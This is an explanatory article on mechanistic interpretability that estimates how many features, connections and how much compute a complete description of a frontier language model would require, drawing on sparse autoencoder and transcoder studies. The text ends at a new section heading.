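# How large a complete mechanistic description of a frontier AI model would be

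## What a complete description of a model would have to list

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A long-standing aim of the field is to break a trained model into pieces that a person can name, then explain what the model does by how those pieces interact. Researchers have done this for very small networks and, in part, for scattered behaviours of large language models, but nobody has done it for a whole large model. It remains unsettled how many pieces and connections a complete description would list, and how many years it would take to write or even read. The answer affects whether the aim is sensible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described full understanding by decomposition as the historical focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, and said that over the past year the team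 had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

### Parameters, activity and the Dallas example

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position with a large set of simple units called neurons. Both components add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

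A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how strongly its units act on one another. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The model's activity is the set of values its units take while it processes a particular prompt. Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and researchers can in principle read all of them and measure all the activity. Even with this information, they cannot predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

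Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model works this out in two steps or has memorised a similar sentence, and found both. Activity that stands for "Dallas" sets off activity that stands for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step route, they replaced the "Texas" activity with the "California" activity from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

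That is an explanation, though a partial one, because it names parts and predicts what will happen when someone tampers with them. A printout of all the parameters does neither, although it is complete in the strictest sense, since anyone with the printout and a plan of the architecture could compute every output the model will ever give. Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 139,000 person-years (own calculation; a person-year is 2,000 hours of one person's work, the unit for every labour figure that follows), and it would not show the reader whether Texas played any part in the answer.

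### Why neurons make awkward parts

A typical neuron in a language model seems to respond to several unrelated things, so labeling each neuron would probably not be enough, even though neurons are the obvious parts to list. Labels would be enough if Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had one neuron for Texas and another for Austin. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads, the separate units inside an attention component.

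The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out on tiny networks. The activity at one place in a network is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for one recognisable concept or property, such as Texas. Only n directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but if n is large, vastly more can be almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference, as the paper calls it, does little harm when features are rarely active, as a Texas feature would be because most texts do not mention Texas.

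In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress twenty artificial features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements. A purely linear network never did this, because storing extra features requires a final step that sets small values to zero and so filters out some of the interference. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also had no single definition of "feature" that satisfied them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count features.

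In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the classic examples of superposition were misreadings. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, taken separately) have one main job. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

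There is firmer evidence that neurons can work as well as features for describing a specific behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they used a good method to score each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted for the behavior almost perfectly, and features did no better. They also traced the city-to-state-to-capital task through neurons and found small sets that map a city to its state. Neurons may turn out to be usable parts, but most published counts are of features, so any estimate has to start with those.

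### How researchers find features and trace them

No label in the network marks the direction for Texas, so researchers train a second, simpler network to find such directions. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model of that year. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the layer's activity x as a weighted sum of directions:

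x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is at the moment (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimizes both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the total activity of the features. Penalizing total activity keeps most of the f's at zero, so that a few features account for each token. The resulting list of directions is the dictionary, and F is its size. Published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have up to 34 million entries, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries in each Sonnet dictionary were active. To label an entry, a person or another language model looks at the passages on which it is most active and describes what they have in common.

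A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed them. To show this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model that uses features instead of neurons. This model is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best version agreed with the original's top choice of next token on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy tokens.

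To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy by adding error terms for everything its reconstruction gets wrong, and they take the original model's attention patterns as given. The corrected copy then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, and researchers can draw its attribution graph, a diagram with a node for each active feature and an arrow for each influence of one feature on another or on the output. An arrow's strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Since a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, researchers then prune the graph by deleting the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. The chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" comes from such a graph, after further simplification by hand. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a piece of behaviour.

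### Parts list, wiring list and traces

A complete description of a model has three parts, which grow for different reasons and need separate estimates.

The parts list gives every feature a label, such as "Texas", "say a capital" or "say Austin", and covers everything the model can represent. Its length depends on how many concepts the model holds and how finely one divides them.

The wiring list gives every connection between features that matters, whatever the prompt. It would record, for example, that the "Texas" feature generally promotes the "say Austin" feature. Ameisen and colleagues call these prompt-independent strengths global weights. Computing them is easier than deciding which ones matter. Because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly every feature has some numerical connection to nearly every later one, including features that are never active together. Ameisen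 and colleagues looked at the strongest raw connections of a feature for naming games and found many that made no obvious sense. The results were more readable when they also considered how often two features are active at the same time, but this correction gave too much weight to some connections whose raw strength was tiny. A wiring list therefore needs a rule for what to leave out, and the choice of rule can change its length enormously.

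Traces record what happens on given prompts. Current methods cannot derive them from the parts and the wiring the way an engineer derives a circuit's behaviour from its diagram, in part because of attention. The graph for the Dallas prompt includes the information that travels from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but it takes the attention pattern as given, so it does not explain why the model moved that information rather than some other. The number of possible prompts is also practically unlimited, so any set of traces covers only a sample.

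Every entry in a complete description starts as a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Validation, which tests whether a description is correct, adds work for each label and each connection. The Sacramento experiment validated a single link in a single trace.

### What "complete" has to mean

Calling a description complete requires specifying at least how much of the model's activity it may leave unexplained, which inputs it must hold for, and how detailed it must be.

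The amount left unexplained depends heavily on how one measures it. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used a harsher measure. He replaced the activity at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, then estimated how much training would produce a model that predicts text as poorly as the altered one. By that measure, the best dictionaries of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. The conversion relies on extrapolated curves, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the main point but replied that the right curve is hard to find. A description of the whole model would need such substitutions at many layers, and the losses could add up.

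Arora and colleagues use two tests for a single circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average value, and a perfect score is 1. Completeness measures how much survives when the units in the circuit are held at their averages instead, and the ideal score is 0. The Dallas example shows why both tests are necessary. An account that included only the route through Texas might reproduce the answer "Austin" well enough, but with that route disabled, the direct connection from "Dallas" would still push towards the same answer.

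Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard for the range of inputs to be covered. They define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. The second part is much easier to satisfy. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original reason for the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone meets it in use. That purpose favours the stricter first part, because the inputs that matter most may be ones nobody has tried. Feature dictionaries, however, are built from samples of text. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active on a sample of ten million tokens, so a feature for a real but very rare concept could easily be counted as dead.

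Researchers have the most freedom in choosing how much detail to include. Lindsey and colleagues found several "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that is active on text about the state's law and government. They merged these features into a single box because the differences did not matter for their prompt, though they might matter for a prompt about Texan courts. They also left out many features with routine but necessary jobs, such as registering that a prompt involves numbers. The diagrams in their paper fall well short of the "overwhelmingly large causal graph" that they say a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would require.

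The strictest available standard comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, treats an explanation as an estimate of how well a model performs, derived from the model's structure rather than simply from running it on examples. The test then adds up, in bits, the surprise that remains, which includes lucky coincidences inside the calculation and any gap between the estimate and the model's actual performance. A model is fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. By this standard, the largest model that Hilton's group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group has not fully understood a 432-parameter network trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence, despite substantial effort.

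Hilton has also estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. A percentage implies a total, and outsiders lack the data to compute one for frontier models. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guesses that its residual stream has about 12,000 dimensions if the model resembles GPT-3 and about 8,000 if it is closer to Meta's Llama 70B. The developers of current frontier models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have not published parameter or feature counts, so every figure for models of that class is an extrapolation from older or smaller ones.

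## Counting features by training larger dictionaries

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, so the size of a single dictionary is weak evidence about how many features a model has. For example, Templeton and colleagues built an autoencoder with room for 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked after training how many were in use. Training several dictionaries of increasing size on the same model is more informative, because it shows whether the extra entries come into use and whether they stand for concepts that the smaller dictionaries lacked.

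### Dictionaries from 2024 to 2026

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. About 2% of the entries were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features.

The share of dead entries seems to depend more on how researchers train the dictionary than on how many features there are to find, so its rise is unlikely to mean that the layer was running out of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published about two weeks later, describes a dictionary with 16 million entries trained on a late layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. Only 7% of its entries were dead, so about 15 million were live. Two changes to the training recipe kept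 the dead share low. Each entry began with the same direction for detecting a feature as for rebuilding it, and an extra training term pushed dead entries to account for error that the live ones had left. Without such measures, up to 90% of entries died.

The count of live features also depends on the sample of 10 million tokens that both groups used to test for dead entries. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in that sample (own calculation).

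In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues spread their features over a whole model instead of a single layer. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and they trained it on about 16 billion tokens. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Their 18-layer test model was easier to describe, as a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5% with 88 active. These errors aren't comparable with the 35% or less that the Sonnet dictionaries left unexplained, because a transcoder approximates the outputs of the MLPs while those dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream.

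Most public dictionaries for newer models are much smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table lists the largest dictionary for several models.

| Model | Year of the dictionary | Part of the model it covers | Entries |
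|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | one middle layer | 34 million |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | one late layer | 16 million |
| 18-layer test model | 2025 | all layers together | 10 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | all layers together | 30 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | one layer (four layers have one this size) | 1 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2026 | one layer (all 48 layers have one this size) | 128,000 |

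The dictionaries in the table have become smaller since 2024, probably because the newer ones serve other purposes, not because models have fewer concepts. The Qwen Team used theirs to steer models, detect toxic text and correct unwanted behaviour such as switching languages in mid-answer. None of this requires a full list of features. On the download page for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends the versions with 64,000 or 256,000 entries over the one with a million. Other research uses similar sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) worked with 163,840 features per layer, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) with at most 262,000.

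At least one group, Goodfire, has trained a dictionary on a model of frontier size. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes its autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire recorded the activity of one layer on 3 billion tokens and used the resulting features to steer the model's reasoning. It described how it collected the data but did not report the number of features.

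Adding up the dictionaries for separate layers counts some features more than once. The 48 dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about 6.3 million entries between them (own calculation), but all the layers share one residual stream, so neighbouring dictionaries learn some of the same features. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the forerunner of the Gemma 3 suite, reported more than 30 million features in over 400 dictionaries and added that many probably overlap. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, they found that entries from different layers represented more or less the same concept, and they had to remove the near-copies.

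Cross-layer transcoders reduce the duplication. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This shortens the list of features but can hide steps that the original model takes.

### Concepts missing from the largest dictionary

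Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to look for gaps in their dictionaries. They gave the model a short phrase that names a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what activates each feature, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description such as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely passed, while one that mentioned only physicists of the period failed.

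Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may miss some features, since it would count one that ranked sixth, or one with a poor description, as absent. But coverage of concepts improved as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if the smaller ones had no room for more features. Some of the added features are narrower versions of old ones, which is known as feature splitting. Others seem to be new. For example, near the features for San Francisco, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

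The result is good evidence that 12 million live features were too few for this one layer, but it gives little idea of how many more there are. If two-fifths of London's boroughs had no feature, most of its streets presumably had none either, and there are thousands of other cities.

### The frequency rule

A concept's chance of having its own feature depends on how often it occurs in text. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, counted how often each name occurs in text resembling the dictionaries' training data, and checked which dictionaries had a feature for it.

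Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. For each dictionary there was a frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have one. In all three cases it was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. If N is the number of live features and p is the concept's frequency per token, the threshold is roughly

p ≈ 1/N

A dictionary with 12 million live features has about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. For the same chance of capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the dictionary would need about a billion live features.

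Templeton and colleagues speculated about a link to Zipf's law. In many collections, including the words of a language, the second most common item is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. If concepts follow this pattern and a dictionary with N live features covers the N most common ones, then the rarest concept it covers is about 1/N as common as the most common concept. The threshold would therefore fall in proportion to 1/N, as observed.

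When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. That is good support for the rule between 1 million and 12 million live features, but a billion is about 80 times the top of that range. The test also covers only things with a simple name, such as zinc, that can be found by searching text for a word. Sarcasm can't be found that way, and the rule may not hold for abstract features like it. The search was also crude, since it would count the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

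It is also unclear whether finding a feature depends on how often its concept appears in the model's training text or in the autoencoder's. The two texts were very similar for Sonnet, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. If the autoencoder's text matters more, a modest dictionary trained on specialised text might find features that a general one would need a billion entries to reach. That would favour domain-specific dictionaries such as those in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which have up to about a million entries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. A complete list of features would still require a dictionary for every domain.

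Templeton and colleagues themselves noted a more basic caveat, that a concept with no feature of its own can still be represented by a combination of features. A feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A thousand features of one kind and a thousand of another can form a million pairs, so a model may be able to represent far more concepts than the number of features needed to describe it. The frequency rule estimates how many features a dictionary needs before a given concept gets its own, but a complete description might not need a separate feature for every concept.

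Under this rule, the number of features to count depends on how rare a concept can be and still be listed. Suppose a model was trained on ten trillion tokens. A concept that occurs 10,000 times in that text has a frequency of one in a billion, so by the rule a dictionary needs a billion live features to include it. For a concept that occurs ten times, the dictionary needs a trillion. But the model may not have learned much from ten mentions, and it may not have room to store that many separate features.

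### Estimates of billions and trillions

The highest published figure comes from OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the 16-million-entry dictionary. It says that to map the concepts in frontier models fully, "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". The accompanying evidence is that when the researchers passed GPT-4's activity through the dictionary, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. This shows that the dictionary leaves out a lot that matters, but not how many features a full one would need. OpenAI gave no calculation for its range, which spans at least three orders of magnitude.

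Templeton and colleagues declined to give an estimate. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and they were unsure whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. Two orders of magnitude more than their 12 million live features would be 1.2 billion (own calculation).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, but he did not show how he derived that figure.

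Two of these three statements come from the same company, so they are not fully independent. They are informed guesses by people who had trained the largest dictionaries, and only the frequency rule uses a measurement to reach a figure in the billions. Because that figure depends on a chosen cutoff for rarity, "a billion features" is best read as a plausible size for a fairly thorough list rather than as a count of the features in the model.

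The number of features may be higher in current frontier models. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With the same number of features active per token, larger models required larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. If this pattern holds, estimates made for 2024 models would be too low for larger successors, but nobody has published a test of this on a 2026 model.

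### What a billion features would cost

The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the amount of training text. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, because the added features are rarer. The number of entries grows in the same proportion, so compute then grows with the square of the number of features.

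Going from 12 million to 1 billion live features means 83 times as many features and 83 times as much text, so the cost rises by a factor of about 7,000. For a trillion features the factor is about 7 billion. (These are own calculations, and they assume that the share of dead entries stays the same.)

Compute may grow more slowly than the square of the number of entries. Gao and colleagues found that the text needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary grew only as the number of entries to the power 0.65. On that trend, the step to a billion entries would take about 1,500 times more compute (own calculation). They pointed out that the trend must eventually break, because otherwise the text per entry would shrink towards zero.

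Text is not the main obstacle at a billion features. The GPT-4 dictionary used about 2,700 tokens for each live feature, and at that rate a billion features would need 2.7 trillion tokens. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics chips, and its 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes. Ten such machines could record one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on 2.7 trillion tokens in a little over seven months and would fill about 30 petabytes. That is a large project, but the first Gemma Scope already stored about 20. A trillion features would need 2,700 trillion tokens, or 270 times the ten-trillion-token training set assumed above. (All the totals for a billion and a trillion features are own calculations.)

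The training itself costs more. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for cross-layer transcoders on two of Google's open models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | Hours on one Nvidia H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The second transcoder takes 18 times as much compute to train as the first. The extra features and text account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the larger model, which has more and wider layers for each feature to write to. A frontier model would increase the compute in the same way, even with the same number of features.

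A transcoder with a billion features for Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, would have 200 times as many features as in the table. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, training it would take 40,000 times as much computation, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations (154 million chip-hours). Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the whole first Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, and *Gemma Scope* put it at over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so these percentages imply about 4 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B. Training the transcoder would therefore take about 600 times as much computation as training the model it describes (own calculation).

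This fits Templeton and colleagues' judgement that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of 2024 would take much more computation than training the model, and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Most of the arithmetic involves inactive features, and Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping it could cut the work by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 21 for Gemma 2 9B. McDougall and colleagues used a method of this kind. The full reduction would bring the computation down to about 30 times that used to train the model. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the work would cost about $310 million without the reduction and $15 million with it. A large developer could afford to try this on a small model, but repeating it on a frontier model, or scaling to a trillion features, would require better methods.

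### Error that more features do not remove

Larger dictionaries are usually better, but not always. Gao and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries contained features for 61 known distinctions, such as a text's sentiment or language, and larger dictionaries generally did better. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 entries on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of the attention components, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably, perhaps because it broke stable features into less consistent fragments. Ameisen and colleagues altered the activity in both the original model (Claude 3.5 Haiku or the test model) and its transcoder-based copy, then compared the effects. The mismatch in the size of the effects grew from layer to layer and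 was worse for larger dictionaries.

For the question of completeness, it matters most how the reconstruction error behaves as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results on GPT-4. It expresses the error L as a share of the error one would make by always guessing the layer's average activity. Here n is the number of entries and k the number active per token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

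The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so adding entries leaves it unchanged. With 128 features active per token, the formula reduces to

L(n) ≈ 2.14 n^(−0.22) + 0.18

The error is then about 23% for 16 million entries, 20% for a billion and 18% for a trillion (own calculation, extending far beyond the sizes the researchers tested). On this fit, about three-quarters of the error at 16 million entries does not depend on the number of entries. Allowing more active features per token lowers the constant slightly, from 20% with 32 to 18% with 128, but makes the description harder to read.

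Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether the formula should have a constant term, but they included one because it made the fit much better. They suggested that the activity might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. The term cannot stay constant however large the dictionary gets. With unlimited entries and only one active at a time, a dictionary could reproduce the activity perfectly by having a separate entry for every possible state. They noted that such a dictionary would be completely uninteresting. An error of zero would therefore not prove that someone had found the model's features.

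Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied this leftover error, which they called "dark matter", in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. They also separated the error into a part that a simple linear formula can predict from the layer's activity and a part that it can't. The second part appeared to contain fewer undiscovered features, but it accounted for a proportionate share of the drop in the model's performance when the reconstruction replaced the real activity, which is evidence that it isn't just noise the model ignores.

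If much of the remaining error is structure that no single direction can capture, a list of linear features will be incomplete however long it grows, and a complete description will also need entries of another kind. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed finding such nonlinear features and determining how much existing dictionaries miss as open problems. Until somebody can say what the remaining error consists of, no test can confirm that every feature of a model has been found. A low error would not be enough, and a check against known concepts, like the one with the London boroughs, can reveal gaps but not rule them out.

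## Whether the feature count belongs to the model or to the tool

Extrapolating from a dictionary to a whole model makes sense only if the model has a definite number of features. Suppose one layer had exactly a million. A good dictionary with two million entries would contain all of them, with the rest dead or duplicated, and one with ten million would contain the same million. Researchers would know they had found every feature because the count would stop rising. So far it has kept rising, partly because larger dictionaries split concepts that smaller ones already contained.

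### Features that split

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of increasing size on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest has one "San Francisco" feature, the next has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, each more specific than the original. The total number of live features rose from about 1 million in the smallest dictionary to 12 million in the largest, so the number of San Francisco features grew about as fast as the total (own calculation). This is a single example, and other features may have split much less.

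A model may well distinguish between eleven aspects of San Francisco, so splitting isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes features hard to count because there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop. The general feature can also disappear from the list. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", then looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. But every feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

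Each of these features may stand for a real difference between contexts. But if Haiku also has a general way of producing "during", no single feature describes it. The researchers worked around this by grouping related features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information. The features of a smaller transcoder would be more general, but they would capture less of what the model computes.

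### Features with holes

A general feature can also fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem feature absorption. Its main example is the word "short", on which one would expect both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature to be active. Because "short" always starts with S, the "short" feature can include the "starts with S" direction, and the general feature can stay inactive on this word. This reduces the penalty that autoencoder training puts on activity.

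If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate features have a total activity of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same activity exactly, with a total of only √2, or about 1.41 (own calculation). The reconstruction error is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the change. The general feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", although most of its examples still fit the simpler label.

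Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and a dictionary of four entries. When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader one, the entry for the broader feature did not activate if the narrower one was present. So a dictionary of the right size can still contain the wrong features.

They then found the "short" case in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off the dictionary's "short" entry had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that entry, switching it off had little effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They studied only first letters in small models, but the cause,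 a narrow concept that always occurs with a broader one, is hardly unique to spelling. A full account of "starts with S" would have to list the general entry and every entry that absorbed part of it, so the number of entries per concept may be much larger than the labels suggest.

### Comparing dictionaries entry by entry

A model has a definite feature count only if there is one correct list of its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, called the items on such a list canonical. The list must be unique and complete, and its items must be atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. To see whether dictionaries approach this ideal, the researchers compared eight for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. The dictionaries doubled in size from 768 entries to 98,304. The researchers also compared two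 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, adds an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the new entry duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they classed an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7.

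Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder) gives figures for the two smallest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger one, 657 were new by this rule, including one for the phrase "make sure". When added one at a time to the smaller dictionary, 628 of the 657 new entries improved it, while 598 of the 879 entries with a close match made it worse. The shortcut therefore works fairly well, but not perfectly.

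In their summary, they put the new share at about 35%. When a dictionary doubles, the added entries make up only half of it, so if 35% of the doubled dictionary is new, about seven in ten of the added entries are new (own calculation).

Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries, which give a better idea of whether the supply of new entries runs out. They started with the smallest dictionary and went through the larger ones in order, adding only entries that didn't closely match any already included.

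| Largest dictionary included | Entries in the combined dictionary | Ratio of combined to largest (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,425 | 93% |
| 12,288 | 10,485 | 85% |
| 49,152 | 40,214 | 82% |

The combined total falls slowly behind the size of the largest dictionary but doesn't level off. This is fairly good evidence that much of the growth isn't just old features being divided more finely. The researchers acknowledged that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a narrower version of an old feature counts as new if its similarity to the old one is just below 0.7. They also didn't check whether the entries added from the same dictionary resembled one another.

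After some retraining, the combined dictionary with 40,214 entries reconstructed the layer better than the ordinary one with 98,304. This was partly because it had many more features active per token, a number that researchers also choose.

Leask and colleagues tested whether entries are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the 49,152-entry dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of an entry's parts, it picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

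Composite entries arise because the dictionary's training favours having few features active at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one needs to be active. The number of combinations grows quickly, so including them can greatly increase the feature count even though the model represents nothing more.

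The 2,304 parts don't replace the large dictionary, because they explained only 55% of the variance in its directions. The other 45% could be real detail or noise. Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size and found a close match for 94% of entries, a result more favourable to a stable count. Training at a given size seems to produce much the same list each time, at least on GPT-2 Small, so the main arbitrary choice is the size. They did not test very large dictionaries such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

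### Quantities that lie on a curve

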